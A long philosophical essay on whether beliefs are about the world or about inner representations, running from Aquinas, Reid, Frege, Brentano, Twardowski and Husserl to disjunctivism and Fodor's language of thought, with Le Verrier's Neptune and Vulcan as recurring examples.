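Thomas Aquinas drew the distinction explicitly in the thirteenth century. He believed that we understand material things through "intelligible species", which are likenesses of a thing's general nature that the intellect abstracts from sensory images. In question 85 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, he asks whether a species is what we understand or that by which we understand. He attributes the first answer to unnamed thinkers who held that we know only what our cognitive powers receive in themselves, and he gives a reasonable argument for their view. What someone is actually understanding must be in his intellect, and when he understands what a stone is, the species is in his intellect and the stone is not.

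Aquinas gives two reasons for rejecting the view that we understand only species. First, the sciences are about the things we understand, so every science would be about only what is in the soul. Second, every judgement would be true. If taste perceives only its own condition, a healthy man who judges that honey is sweet and a sick man who judges that it is bitter are both right, because each is judging how the honey affects his own tongue. This brings back the ancient claim that whatever seems to be so is so.

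The argument from science would not persuade anyone willing to accept that astronomy is about the soul. The argument from truth is better, but it needs some care. Aquinas says that contradictory judgements would both be true, but two men who each judge their own tongue do not contradict each other, and neither do two astronomers who each think about their own idea. He also assumes that a judgement about an impression attributes to it only what the impression presents. Without that assumption, the view makes too many beliefs false instead of too many true, as it did with Le Verrier's beliefs about Neptune.

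He holds instead that the intellect understands by means of the species, as a fire heats other things by means of its heat. The intellect can also reflect on itself and understand the species, but it primarily understands the thing of which the species is a likeness. He answers the argument that what we understand must be in the intellect by saying that it is there only through its likeness. When we see the colour of an apple without its smell, the colour is still in the apple, and sight accounts only for our perceiving it without the smell.

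### The theory of ideas

Many seventeenth-century philosophers wrote as though Aquinas was wrong. John Locke used "idea" for whatever is the object of the understanding when a person thinks, and he held that the mind has no immediate object except its own ideas. He himself asked how a mind that perceives only its ideas could know that they agree with things. But in 1683 Antoine Arnauld argued against Nicolas Malebranche that an idea is the act of perceiving the world, not a separate being through which we perceive it.

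The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the most sustained attack on the theory of ideas, especially in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He found the theory in Descartes, Malebranche, Locke, Berkeley and Hume, and thought it had grown out of Aristotle's account of perception. Reid says he once believed the theory himself, and followed Berkeley in denying the existence of matter, until its consequences led him to ask what evidence there was for the theory. Ordinary people think the sun and moon they see are far away and existed before anyone looked. According to the theory, what they see is in their own minds and lasts only as long as they perceive it.

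A follower of Locke could reply that ordinary people are mistaken. Reid's answer to Hume is harder to dismiss. Hume had argued that what we see must be an image, because the table we see seems to shrink as we move away from it while the real table does not change. Reid points out that a table of fixed size *ought* to look smaller from further away, and that we can use geometry to work out by how much. The apparent shrinking is therefore what we should expect if we are seeing the real table. This removes Hume's reason for saying that we don't see the real table, though it does not prove that we do.

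Reid replaced ideas with acts of the mind. He held that having an idea of something, in the everyday sense, is conceiving it, and that conceiving is something a person does, not something he looks at. He applied this even to things that do not exist. He said that when he conceived a centaur, he conceived an animal, not the image of an animal, and that he could tell the two apart without any danger of mistake. This point has the same form as the premise that no idea is a planet.

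Reid may have been unfair to some of his targets. The historian John Yolton, for example, argued that neither Descartes nor Locke took ideas to be inner things that stand between the mind and the world.

### The sun and the Moon

John Stuart Mill came to the question through language. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he asks whether names are names of things or of our ideas of things, and he disagrees with Hobbes, who had said that names are signs of our conceptions. When Mill says that the sun is the cause of day, he means that one physical fact causes another, not that his idea of the sun causes his idea of day. The sun would still cause day even if someone thought of the sun at midnight without going on to think of day.

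Mill's wider target was the doctrine that a proposition expresses a relation between two ideas, which he thought had done great damage to logic. He grants that nobody can believe gold is yellow without having an idea of gold, but he says the belief is about the gold. His later analysis of matter as a permanent possibility of sensation complicates this a little, though such a possibility is still not an idea in the speaker's head.

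The German logician Gottlob Frege argued against people who wanted to base arithmetic on psychology. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he says that astronomy studies the planets, not ideas of the planets, and that the objects of arithmetic are not ideas either. If the number two were an idea, each person would have their own, and there might be millions of twos. This is Aquinas's argument from science applied to numbers, where it is less obvious that the science is about anything outside the mind.

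Frege's remark about the Moon comes from "On Sense and Reference" (1892). He imagines an idealist or a sceptic asking how he knows that the name "the Moon" refers to anything. Frege replies that when someone says the Moon is smaller than the Earth, he does not intend to speak of his idea of the Moon. If he did, he would say "my idea of the Moon". Frege admits that the speaker only presupposes that there is a Moon, and could be wrong. Intending to talk about the Moon therefore does not guarantee that the speaker succeeds, and the sceptic may feel that Frege has changed the subject.

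Frege distinguished a name's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. He distinguished both from the ideas that people associate with the name. He illustrated this with someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference. The image inside the telescope corresponds to the sense, because it shows the Moon from only one side but several observers can use it. The image on an observer's retina corresponds to an idea, which belongs to one person. An observer needs a retinal image to see the Moon, but he observes the Moon, not the image.

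### Brentano's immanent objects

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano looked for a feature that distinguishes mental phenomena, such as seeing and judging, from physical phenomena, by which he mostly meant things like colours and sounds. He proposed that every mental phenomenon, and no physical one, has what medieval philosophers called the "intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object". McAlister points out in *Franz Brentano and Intentional Inexistence* that the prefix in "inexistence" indicates location, so the phrase means that the object exists in the mind, not that it is nonexistent, as readers can easily assume.

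In the same passage, Brentano also described this feature in other ways, including as "direction toward an object" and "immanent objectivity". Ierna, in *Improper Intentions of ambiguous objects*, counts six descriptions in all. They are not obviously equivalent. Le Verrier's letter, for example, was directed to Berlin but did not contain Berlin. Roderick Chisholm, whose reading of the passage became standard, thought it combined a psychological thesis with an ontological one. Fisette, in *Brentano on Presenting Something as an Intentional Object*, describes these as the claims that mental acts refer to objects and that those objects have a special mode of being within the mind.

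In a footnote reproduced in Moran's *Intentionality* (2013), Brentano traces the doctrine to Aristotle and other authors, including Aquinas, who taught that the object of a thought is intentionally in the thinker. Aquinas did teach this, but he also taught that the object is there only through a likeness, and that the likeness is not what we primarily understand.

Brentano developed the idea in lectures between 1880 and 1890. *Intentionality and Reference* (Taieb, 2017) reports that he called the immanent object "unreal", meaning that it exists but can neither act on anything nor undergo any effect. On this account, when someone thinks of a centaur, the thought is about a causally inert centaur in their mind. The account would also give Le Verrier something to think about when he thought about Vulcan. It works much less well for ordinary thoughts. If I think about my cat, I am thinking about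 an animal that can knock over a vase, which a causally inert cat cannot do.

### Twardowski separates content from object

Denials caused particular trouble for Brentano, who held that to judge is to accept or reject an object. Someone who judges that there is no aether (a substance physicists once thought filled space) must then reject either an immanent aether, which exists in the mind, or one outside the mind, which is not there to be rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* reports that philosophers had been raising such difficulties since 1889.

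Twardowski, a student of Brentano, responded in *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894). He argued that every mental act has both a content and an object, and is directed towards the object. We present the object *through* the content, which is literally in the mind and lasts only as long as the act. The object is generally outside the mind and does not depend on the act. What Brentano had called the immanent object was really the content. For example, someone who denies that the aether exists is rejecting the aether, not the content in his mind.

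Twardowski thought that people confused the two because we call both of them "presented", and he compared this with two senses of "painted". A painter who paints a landscape also paints a picture, so "a painted landscape" can mean either the countryside she depicted or the picture she made of it. "The planet in Le Verrier's thought" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the planet he was thinking about or whatever in his mind made the thought one about a planet.

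Twardowski's main argument for distinguishing content from object is that two contents can have the same object. For example, people can think of Venus as Hesperus or as Phosphorus. His own example was Salzburg, which can be thought of as the Roman town of Juvavum or as the birthplace of Mozart. The argument seems right, and it is close to Frege's argument that sense differs from reference. But Twardowski's contents are private mental items, like Frege's ideas, and he also took them to be the meanings of words. If so, it is hard to see how two people could mean the same thing by a word.

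Bernard Bolzano had already drawn the distinction in 1837, but he allowed that some presentations have no object. Twardowski disagreed, and held that even a presentation of something contradictory has an object as well as a content. So the aether is still an object on his view, though a nonexistent one.

### Husserl removes the inner object

Edmund Husserl, another student of Brentano, at first approached concepts through the mental operations by which we acquire them, in his *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891). Frege reviewed the book savagely in 1894. By 1900 Husserl had changed his mind and was attacking the intrusion of psychology into logic, often with the same arguments as Frege. In his preface to Husserl's *The Shorter Logical Investigations* (2001), Michael Dummett says that many people think Frege's review profoundly influenced Husserl, though some reject this.

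Husserl criticises the idea of immanent objects in the fifth of the *Logical Investigations* (1901). On his account, an experience has a quality, which makes it a judgement, say, rather than a wish, and a "matter", which determines what it is directed at and how, but it does not contain its object. In a passage quoted in *Finding the Noema*, he says that when we represent a house, "the intentional object is precisely the house", and a house is not part of anyone's experience.

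Husserl also considers someone who thinks of the god Jupiter. However carefully we analyse this person's experience, we will not find Jupiter in it, so Jupiter is not really an immanent object. He is not outside the mind either, because he does not exist. But the thought is still of Jupiter. If Jupiter did exist, the experience need not be any different, and its object would be Jupiter himself. Husserl concludes that the intentional object of a thought is the same as its actual object, and the same as its external object if it has one, and that it is absurd to distinguish them. On this view, the Neptune that Le Verrier had in mind was the same Neptune that Galle saw through the telescope.

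In an appendix, Husserl attacks the theory that we reach outer things through inner images. He observes that a thing is an image only for someone who takes it as one, so the theory leads to the same regress as the claim that we reach a planet by thinking about our idea of it. According to a review of Mark Textor's *Brentano's Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Textor raises this regress against Brentano's own use of immanent objects as intermediaries.

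Aquinas had kept the inner likeness but changed its role. Husserl went further. According to Meixner, in *Husserl's Classical Conception of Intentionality*, he rejected the thesis that intentionality can work only through representations and considered directedness intrinsic to conscious experience. He still distinguished an act's content from its object, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* explains, but he did not treat the content as another thing the act was about.

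### The man who promises to marry

Brentano turned against immanent objects too. *Brentano’s Reism* follows the change in his letters to Anton Marty, his closest pupil. In January 1903 he still held that when someone thinks of the sun, a thought-of sun exists as well as the thinker. He counted this thought-of sun among the unreal things he called "beings of reason". By September he was telling Marty that he was trying again to understand them.

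The marriage example belongs to this later period. In a remark quoted by Taieb, Brentano says it is "paradoxical in the highest degree" to suppose that a man promises to marry a being of reason and keeps his word by marrying a real person. A promise is a good example because it is clear what would count as keeping it. If the man had promised to marry an unreal object in his mind, he would break his promise by marrying the woman.

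Brentano then dropped immanent objects and came to hold that only concrete individual things exist. He still held that thoughts are directed at objects, but the objects did not have to exist. Taieb argues that he also recognised a second relation, a peculiar kind of similarity, which holds between a thinker and the object of his thought only when the object exists. In a manuscript of 1908, Brentano says that if Jupiter existed, a person thinking of him would correspond to him, but that this correspondence would not be the person's mental relation to what he is thinking of. The thought can therefore be about Jupiter whether or not Jupiter exists. Brentano said little to explain the similarity, which remains rather mysterious.

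### Did the early Brentano hold the view?

Brentano denied ever making the mistake. On 17 March 1905 he wrote to Marty that he had never taken the immanent object to be the same as the "presented object". When someone thinks of a horse, he said, the object is "horse", not "presented horse". He was defending himself against Alois Höfler, who had accused him of confusing content with object. *The road to ideelle Verähnlichung* (Cesalli and Taieb 2012) reports Höfler's recollection that he had once raised the distinction with Brentano, who dismissed it by asking what sort of difference that was supposed to be.

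Most scholars have not taken the letter at face value. On the traditional reading, which Oskar Kraus, Chisholm, Barry Smith and Arkadiusz Chrudzimski have defended, the early Brentano thought that the object of a thought about a horse was a thought-of horse, which existed only in the mind. Its defenders say he abandoned this view after 1903 and by 1905 had forgotten that he had once held it. A minority, including Werner Sauer, Mauro Antonelli and Guillaume Fréchette, believe the letter. They say that the object was always simply the horse, and that the thought-of horse is a "correlate" of the act of thinking, a correlate we notice only when we reflect on our own thought. Antonelli blames Marty for confusing the two.

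The minority can cite the *Psychology* itself. Alexander Bain had argued that it is contradictory to suppose we know things other than as perceived. Brentano replied that being presented, unlike intensity, is not part of a colour, so there is no contradiction in a colour that nobody presents. He also says that the concept of sound is not relative. A thought-of horse, by contrast, cannot exist unless someone is thinking of it. So if colours and sounds are the objects of perception, they do not seem to be correlates.

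Brentano's lectures of 1884–85 count against the minority. Ierna quotes one passage in which Brentano speaks of "intentional correlatives (immanent objects)" and another in which he explains "the presented" as the intentional object. He later said he had never made these equations. McAlister cites another early text, according to which nobody can contemplate an A unless there is a contemplated A, but this fits either reading because both sides accept that there are correlates.

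The lectures seem to me better evidence than the letter for what Brentano believed in the 1880s, since he wrote the letter twenty years later, after he had changed his mind about unreal things. The lectures are weaker evidence about 1874. He may not have had a settled view then, and several phrases in the famous passage fit either interpretation. Some scholars look for a position between the two. Fisette suggests that the correlate was a content that mediated between the act and its object, which would bring Brentano's view close to Twardowski's. Ierna thinks the notion of an intentional object was unavoidably ambiguous whenever Brentano applied it to perception of the external world.

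Even if the minority are right, the objection still partly applies to Brentano's view in 1874. He held that colours and sounds do not really exist outside our sensations and are only signs of an unknown reality that causes them. Fisette emphasises that Brentano took these appearances, not the reality behind them, to be the primary objects of consciousness. Someone who looks at a horse would then perceive an appearance rather than the horse itself.

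## Could true beliefs be about the world and false ones about representations?

The veridical-belief objection concerns only true beliefs, so someone could accept it and still hold that false beliefs are about representations. On this split view, Le Verrier was thinking about a planet when he was right about Neptune, but about a representation inside him when he was wrong. The view is attractive because it keeps inner objects for the cases that led people to propose them.

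Ordinary false beliefs are about the world too. Le Verrier believed that Neptune's mean distance from the Sun was about 36 astronomical units. His belief was false because Neptune is not that far away, so it was about Neptune. If it had been about his idea of Neptune, a colleague who told him the planet's actual distance would not have been correcting him.

The split view is circular because it makes what a belief is about depend on whether the belief is true, which already depends on what the belief is about. For some beliefs, this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a child believes that Neptune is smaller than the Moon. If the belief is false, then on this view it is about the child's idea of Neptune, which fits inside a head and is therefore smaller than the Moon, so the belief is true. If the belief is true, it is about Neptune itself, which is much larger than the Moon, so the belief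 is false.

A belief can also become false without any change in the believer. Someone who believes that Neptune is in a certain constellation will eventually be wrong, because the planet moves, but she is still thinking about Neptune after it crosses the boundary. Truth is not generally thought to be a mental feature of a belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) remarks, even if we sometimes find it useful to group a person's true beliefs together.

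Philosophers of perception distinguish illusions from hallucinations, and this is a better place to draw the line than between true and false beliefs. In an illusion, a person sees a real thing that looks different from how it is, such as a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting. In a hallucination, the person seems to see a wall when none is there. Le Verrier's mistaken belief about Neptune's distance was like an illusion, and it fits Plato's account of false belief as taking a real subject to be other than it is. His belief in Vulcan was more like a hallucination. The compromise therefore applies, if at all, to thoughts about what does not exist.

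### Inner objects for Vulcan only

On the restricted version, all Le Verrier's beliefs about Neptune were about the planet itself, including his mistaken belief about its distance, but his beliefs about Vulcan were about his idea of Vulcan. There is some reason to treat the cases differently. Sainsbury (2017) points out in *Intentional Relations* that thinking about Obama and thinking about Pegasus seem to be the same sort of activity, but only the thought about Obama seems to relate us to what we are thinking about.

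The restricted version has the same strange consequences about Vulcan as the uniform one. If thoughts about Vulcan are about the idea of Vulcan, which exists, then people who deny that Vulcan exists are wrong, and Le Verrier already had what he was looking for. These consequences are probably reason enough to reject the restricted version. But even a philosopher who could answer this objection would have to justify treating the two kinds of thought so differently.

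In Bourget and Mendelovici's 2024 dialogue *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Concretus thinks that intentionality is a relation to ordinary things like Justin Bieber. Santa Claus is a problem for this view because he doesn't exist, so Concretus suggests that in such cases we represent something else, "perhaps something abstract or mental". Abstractus replies that this is ad hoc, because the only reason to believe it is that it saves Concretus's theory. Abstractus adds that we could not tell by introspection alone that our thoughts about Santa Claus had a different nature from our thoughts about Bieber, and that our thoughts about Bieber play the same part in inference and in producing behaviour whether or not he exists.

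Both points apply to Le Verrier. He could not tell from his own state of mind which of the planets he proposed was real, and he reasoned and acted in much the same way about each.

Concretus later accepts that, on the split view, if Bieber suddenly disappeared, "my thoughts would instantly be changed" and would no longer be about Bieber. Concretus offers this as something one can at least imagine, and Abstractus answers that even if the position is coherent, it is implausible. An astronomical example shows why. Light takes about four hours to reach us from Neptune, so if the planet had vanished an hour before Galle looked for it, he would have seen it as usual. Yet on the split view, he would have stopped thinking about a planet and started thinking about an idea before the planet's disappearance could have affected him.

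The defender could allow thoughts to be about things that used to exist. We seem able to think about Socrates himself, although he is dead. Galle could then go on thinking about Neptune after it vanished. But what Le Verrier was thinking about would still depend on whether a planet had ever existed, which he had no way of detecting.

That dependence is not absurd in itself. Anyone who says that Le Verrier thought about Neptune should accept that he could not have done so if the planet had never existed. The split view is peculiar because, when there is no planet, it makes the thinker's idea the object of the thought instead. Le Verrier had an idea of Neptune as well as an idea of Vulcan, and he seems to have used them in the same way. Vulcan's absence might well leave his thought without an object, but it is much harder to see how it could make his idea of Vulcan that object.

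### The spreading step

In a footnote, Bourget and Mendelovici describe Abstractus's argument as a generalisation of the "spreading step" in arguments about illusion and hallucination. The name comes from the philosopher Paul Snowdon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) explains how the step works. Suppose that someone hallucinates a snow-covered churchyard and cannot tell the experience from really seeing one. The argument begins with the hallucination, which Snowdon calls the base case, and spreads the result to ordinary perception:

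1. A person who hallucinates a churchyard is not directly aware of a churchyard.
2. The same account must apply to the experience of a person who sees a churchyard.

Therefore, a person who sees a churchyard is not directly aware of it either.

The premise about hallucination is true more or less by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on the spreading step, the claim that the same account must apply to both experiences. People usually support this claim by pointing out that the experiences seem exactly alike to the person who has them. The argument from Vulcan to Neptune had the same form.

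Abstractus uses the step without concluding that we always think about representations. By itself, the step implies only that the two kinds of thought need the same treatment. A philosopher could treat them the same way by denying that either is a relation to an object.

The argument about hallucination is also purely negative. Its conclusion is that we are not directly aware of churchyards. Many philosophers say that we are aware of sense data instead, but this requires the further premise that we are always directly aware of *something*. Similarly, Le Verrier was not thinking about any existing planet in 1859, but this does not imply that he was thinking about some other existing thing.

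### Disjunctivism about perception

A defender of the split view could reject the spreading step, as disjunctivists about perception do. Disjunctivists hold that seeing a churchyard and having an indistinguishable hallucination of one are fundamentally different kinds of experience.

J. M. Hinton first set out the position clearly in 1967. He thought that a woman who says she seems to see a flash of light might be saying only that *either* she sees a flash *or* she is having the illusion of seeing one, rather than reporting an experience she could have with or without a flash. This disjunction gives the theory its name. Someone might object that people could not mistake one for the other unless the two shared some obvious property. Hinton replied that they might merely seem to share one.

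Snowdon, who developed the theory himself, found a gap in Hinton's reasoning. An either-or statement can still describe a single kind of thing. For example, a number that is either 2 or an odd prime is simply a prime number. Hinton therefore did not show that there is no common experience, though he challenged the assumption that there must be one.

Others had more positive reasons for the theory. John McDowell wanted to explain how seeing something can give us better grounds for belief than hallucinating it. On his account, when it appears to someone that there is a churchyard, either this is a mere appearance or the fact itself is manifest to her. M. G. F. Martin holds that when a person sees a churchyard, the churchyard is a constituent of her experience, so she could not have that kind of experience without it. A hallucination must therefore be a different kind of experience, however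 similar it seems. Martin also argues that his opponents credit us with too much self-knowledge. They assume that any experience we can't distinguish from seeing must share the conscious character of seeing, which implies that we could always tell by introspection when that character is missing.

Disjunctivists are right that two mental states can be indistinguishable without being of the same kind. But this does not show that unsuccessful thoughts are about representations, which is the other half of the split view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes disjunctivists as holding that we are aware of sense data when we hallucinate and of objects in the world when we perceive. That would be the split view applied to perception, and Martin has a good argument against it.

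Suppose a scientist makes someone hallucinate a churchyard by putting her brain into the state it would be in if she were seeing one. If this brain state is enough to make her aware of a sense datum, she should also be aware of one when she really sees a churchyard, because her brain is then in the same state. The sense datum would seem to explain what seeing the churchyard is like for her, leaving nothing for the churchyard itself to explain. Philosophers call this the screening-off problem.

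The split view of thought has the same problem. Whatever Le Verrier did to make his idea of Vulcan the object of his thought, he presumably also did with his idea of Neptune. His idea of Neptune should then have been an object of his thought too, which would make the planet seem unnecessary. A defender can stipulate that an idea becomes the object only when there is no planet, but that doesn't explain what makes it the object.

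Martin avoids the problem by giving hallucinations no inner objects. He says that when a hallucination has the same immediate cause as seeing a churchyard, it seems like a churchyard only because the person cannot tell by introspection that she is not seeing one. Many philosophers find this unsatisfying. Susanna Siegel objects that a dog can presumably have experiences even though it cannot introspect and compare them. Tyler Burge thinks that disjunctivism conflicts with the science of vision. Still, a disjunctivist can accept that perception and hallucination have something in common, and the theory is more defensible if she does.

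### Thoughts that need their objects

Gareth Evans and McDowell hold a related view about thought. A gardener can think that the tallest rose in her garden is lovely, or look at a rose and think that *that* rose is lovely. Aasen's *Thought Without Illusion* takes this contrast from Robin Jeshion to explain singular thought, which picks out a particular thing without relying on a description of it. On Evans's account, a thought about *that* rose "simply could not exist in the absence of the object". If the gardener is hallucinating the rose, she does not have the thought, although it seems to her that she does.

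Jacob treats how a belief can be both local and relational as a central puzzle about intentionality. A state inside the gardener could still depend on a flower outside her, just as many ordinary things depend on facts outside them. Whether a banknote is genuine, for example, depends on who printed it. A perfect forgery would have the same ink in the same places and would still not be money.

On this view, the gardener fails to have a thought at all, so there is no thought to be about a representation. The obvious problem is that someone who seems to herself to be thinking would then not be thinking, at least not in the way she supposes. When Concretus suggests that thoughts about Santa Claus have no content, Abstractus objects that our minds are surely not empty when we have them. Thinking that Santa Claus is jolly also differs from thinking that Pegasus is jolly, and it is hard to say how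 if we are thinking nothing both times.

Evans makes his view easier to accept by allowing that the hallucinating person's mind need not be "wholly vacant". Images and words may pass through it, and she may have other thoughts. For example, the gardener could still believe that there is a lovely rose in front of her, and this false belief would explain why she reaches to pick it. Martin, in *Particular Thoughts & Singular Thought*, separates two claims that Evans and McDowell tend to conflate. One can say that the gardener could not have had a thought with exactly that content without the rose, and leave open whether she would have had a different thought instead.

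Le Verrier's thought about Vulcan is not a good example of a thought that needs its object. Martin notes that Evans also recognised names that we introduce by description, and did not think we need an existing object to think with them. "Vulcan" seems to be such a name, since Le Verrier thought of Vulcan as a planet that caused Mercury's excess motion. If so, we can accept that he had a thought, even though it was about nothing. We would still have to explain how it differs from other thoughts about nothing.

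Lescarbault is a better example. In March 1859 he believed he was watching a dark body cross the Sun, and he may well have thought "that is a planet". If he was looking at a sunspot, he was thinking about that sunspot but was wrong about what it was. If he was looking at nothing, on Evans's view he did not have the thought "that is a planet", although he could still have believed that some planet or other was crossing the Sun.

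Aasen wants to keep the idea that singular thoughts depend on their objects without saying that people can be under the illusion of thinking. Aasen proposes that the hallucinating person does have a singular thought, about an object that exists partly because her mind is directed at it. This is close to the split view, though Aasen's object is not a representation. On this proposal, the gardener is right that she is thinking about something, but she takes it to be a flower, and a flower's existence doesn't depend on anyone thinking about it. She would still be badly mistaken about what she was thinking about, and it is not clear that this is much better than being mistaken about whether she was having the thought at all.

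### How much does the likeness prove?

Two thoughts can seem exactly alike and still have different objects. Martin imagines pointing at the first duck on the production line in a rubber-duck factory, which he calls Huey, and judging that it is yellow. If an indistinguishable duck had come off the line at that moment, he would have been thinking about that duck instead of Huey. The thought would have seemed the same to him, and he would have pointed in the same direction. On his account, the two thoughts would even have been of the same kind despite their different objects, because each would have used a general ability to think about whatever is conspicuous at the time.

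If two thoughts play the same psychological role, that is better evidence that they have something in common. Scott Sturgeon argues this way about perception. A person will dodge if a rock seems to be flying towards her, whether she is seeing a rock or hallucinating one, and the most obvious explanation is that she is in the same kind of mental state in both cases. Disjunctivists can reply that she reacts the same way because she can't tell the difference, just as a shopkeeper who can't recognise a forged banknote will give the same change for it as for a real one. But the shopkeeper does so because the two notes look alike, which is a feature they share. The reply explains why a difference in kind might not show up in behaviour, but it still requires some common factor.

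In Le Verrier's case, the common factor could well have been a representation of an unseen planet, which guided his reasoning and his search. If so, the spreading step has some force against the split view. A representation that played the same role in 1846 and in 1859 should not be what he was thinking about in one year and merely a means of thinking in the other. A defender of the split view would have to find some difference in how Le Verrier used the two representations, and there does not seem to have been one.

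## Does the objection refute the representational theory of mind?

Le Verrier may have used a representation of an unseen planet both when he was right and when he was wrong. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most influential account of how people could think with representations in this way, the representational theory of mind. The veridical-belief objection works only against theories that say beliefs are *about* representations, and Fodor's doesn't say that. His theory seems vulnerable to the objection because it says that believing is a relation to an inner representation, which he sometimes calls the belief's object.

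### Sentences in the head

In a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, Fodor begins with someone who thinks that Marvin is melancholy. To think this is to represent Marvin in a certain way, and Fodor doesn't see how anyone could do that without being related to a representation whose content is that Marvin is melancholy. Thoughts can then differ in the representation involved, as when someone thinks that Sam is melancholy, or in the person's relation to the same representation, as when someone hopes that Marvin is melancholy.

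Fodor also holds that these representations are sentences in a language of thought, often called Mentalese. It isn't English or French, and its sentences are physical states of the brain. Like English sentences, they have parts, and their meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Le Verrier's inner sentence about Neptune's position would have separate parts for Neptune, Uranus, and the relation of lying beyond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued for this view on the grounds that the best psychological theories of the 1970s already assumed it.

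Fodor also claims that thinking is computation. A computer changes symbols according to rules that depend on the symbols' form, roughly their shape, and not on their meaning. Fodor thinks mental processes must work this way too, and he calls this requirement the formality condition.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, some philosophers accept that believing is a relation to a representation but deny that the representation has to be a sentence, or leave open whether it does.

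In 1978 Hartry Field suggested splitting the question of what it is to believe something into two smaller questions, and Fodor's theory has the same structure. For the belief about Neptune, it comes to this:

Le Verrier believes that Neptune lies beyond Uranus if and only if there is an inner sentence S such that

1. Le Verrier stands in the belief relation to S, and
2. S means that Neptune lies beyond Uranus.

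The belief relation is functional, meaning it depends on what S does inside Le Verrier. Philosophers often say, metaphorically, that S is in his "belief box". Pautz, in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, gives the example of a chimpanzee that gets termites out of a hole with a stick. On Fodor's theory, the chimp has one inner sentence that means that putting the stick down the hole will get it termites, and another that means that it will get termites. The first counts as a belief and the second as a desire because together they cause the action that will satisfy the desire if the belief is true.

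An account of the belief relation would explain why Le Verrier believed that Neptune lies beyond Uranus rather than wanting it to, but not why his belief was about Neptune. To explain that, we need to know what gives S its meaning, and a philosopher could answer either question without being able to answer the other.

### Two senses of "object of belief"

To use the veridical-belief objection against Fodor, one would have to argue roughly that Le Verrier's belief was not true because it was a relation to an inner sentence, and no inner sentence is a planet beyond Uranus.

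The conclusion doesn't follow. It would if a belief were always about whatever the believer is related to, but the schema doesn't imply this. On Fodor's theory, Le Verrier's belief is true if S is true, and S is true if Neptune lies beyond Uranus. It makes no difference that S is in Paris. Similarly, his belief about Neptune's distance is false because of where the planet is, not where his brain is.

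Speech is a parallel case. When Le Verrier told someone that Neptune lies beyond Uranus, he uttered a French sentence, and uttering is a relation between a speaker and a sentence. Yet he was talking about Neptune, not the sentence. He did so by uttering a sentence that was about Neptune.

"Object of belief" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean what the believer is related to, which on Fodor's theory is an inner sentence, or what the belief is about, which in this case is Neptune. The objection refutes the view that beliefs are about inner sentences, but it does not count against the view that believing consists in being related to them.

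Fodor's wording makes the confusion easy. In the 1980 paper he says that two mental states of the same person, involving the same relation (both beliefs, say), can differ in type only if "the representations which constitute their objects" differ in form. Protevi (2016), in *Jerry Fodor, "Propositional Attitudes"*, summarises an earlier paper as making representations "the immediate objects of mental states", which sounds much like Locke.

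But a few pages after calling representations the objects of mental states, Fodor uses "object" in the other sense. He says that what a person does depends on how that person "represents the objects of his wants", and gives the example of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta. The object of this want is a woman. Oedipus courts her because he represents her to himself as Jocasta and not as his mother.

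Fodor also discusses a program by Terry Winograd that seems to move toy blocks around and talk about them. There are no blocks, but the programmer has arranged the computer's memory as it would be if there were. Fodor says that the "nominal object" of the program's actions and conversations "actually isn't there". The memory states are there, so they can't be the object he means. He also says that when he thinks that the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts won 28 games, he is thinking about Roberts. According to Pautz, Fodor held that we never think about our inner sentences.

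So I don't think he falls into the confusion, though he could have saved his readers some trouble by choosing another word.

Fodor holds that mental processes respond only to the form of inner sentences, and he even calls his approach "methodological solipsism". This is a subtler reason to suspect that his theory cuts us off from the world. But what a process inside a person responds to need not be what the person is thinking about. When Le Verrier wrote to Galle in Berlin, the muscles of his hand responded to signals from his nerves, not to Galle.

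### Is a proposition what a belief is about?

The same ambiguity arises for philosophers who have no interest in inner sentences. On the classical view, developed mainly by Frege and Russell, to believe something is to be related to a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "the Earth moves" and "la Terra si muove" express the same one. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the object of Galileo's belief is the proposition that the Earth moves.

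There are good reasons to say this. If Galileo and Sara both believe that the Earth moves, there is something they both believe, and it is true. Sara could not share an inner sentence in Galileo's head, but she might share a proposition with him.

Galileo's belief that the Earth moves was about the Earth, not a proposition. Frege thought that propositions exist outside space and time, and if he was right, no proposition moves. If Galileo had been attributing motion to a proposition, his belief would therefore have been false.

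John Searle replies that the proposition is the content of the belief, not its object. As a review of his book *Intentionality* explains, he thinks the object of a belief is an ordinary thing, which we call an intentional object only because someone has an intentional state about it. The object of Galileo's belief is the Earth, and the proposition that the Earth moves is how the belief represents it as being. This seems right. What Galileo believed can't be the thing his belief was about, because what he believed is true and the Earth is neither true nor false.

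Searle concludes that we shouldn't think of a belief as a relation between a believer and a proposition. McKinsey (1999) also rejects the relational view in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, because of how sentences about belief work. They may be right, but the veridical-belief objection doesn't show that they are. Neptune's mass of about 17 Earths relates it to the number 17, but it doesn't follow that the number has a mass. In the same way, a belief might relate Galileo to a proposition without being about the proposition.

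Fodor wants both propositions and sentences. On Protevi's summary, he thinks that a person can be related to a proposition only by way of an inner sentence that expresses it, since a sentence in the brain can have causes and effects and a proposition presumably can't. Someone who asks for "the object" of Le Verrier's belief might then be asking for any of three things:

| What the question might mean | Answer |
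|---|---|
| What was he related to, as a matter of psychology? | An inner sentence |
| What did he believe? | That Neptune lies beyond Uranus |
| What was his belief about? | Neptune |

In the terminology of vehicle, content and object, the sentence is the vehicle, the proposition is the content, and the planet is the object.

### What inner sentences could explain

If we don't think about our inner sentences, what are they for? Fodor's best answer is that they explain how one thought can cause another in a way that makes sense.

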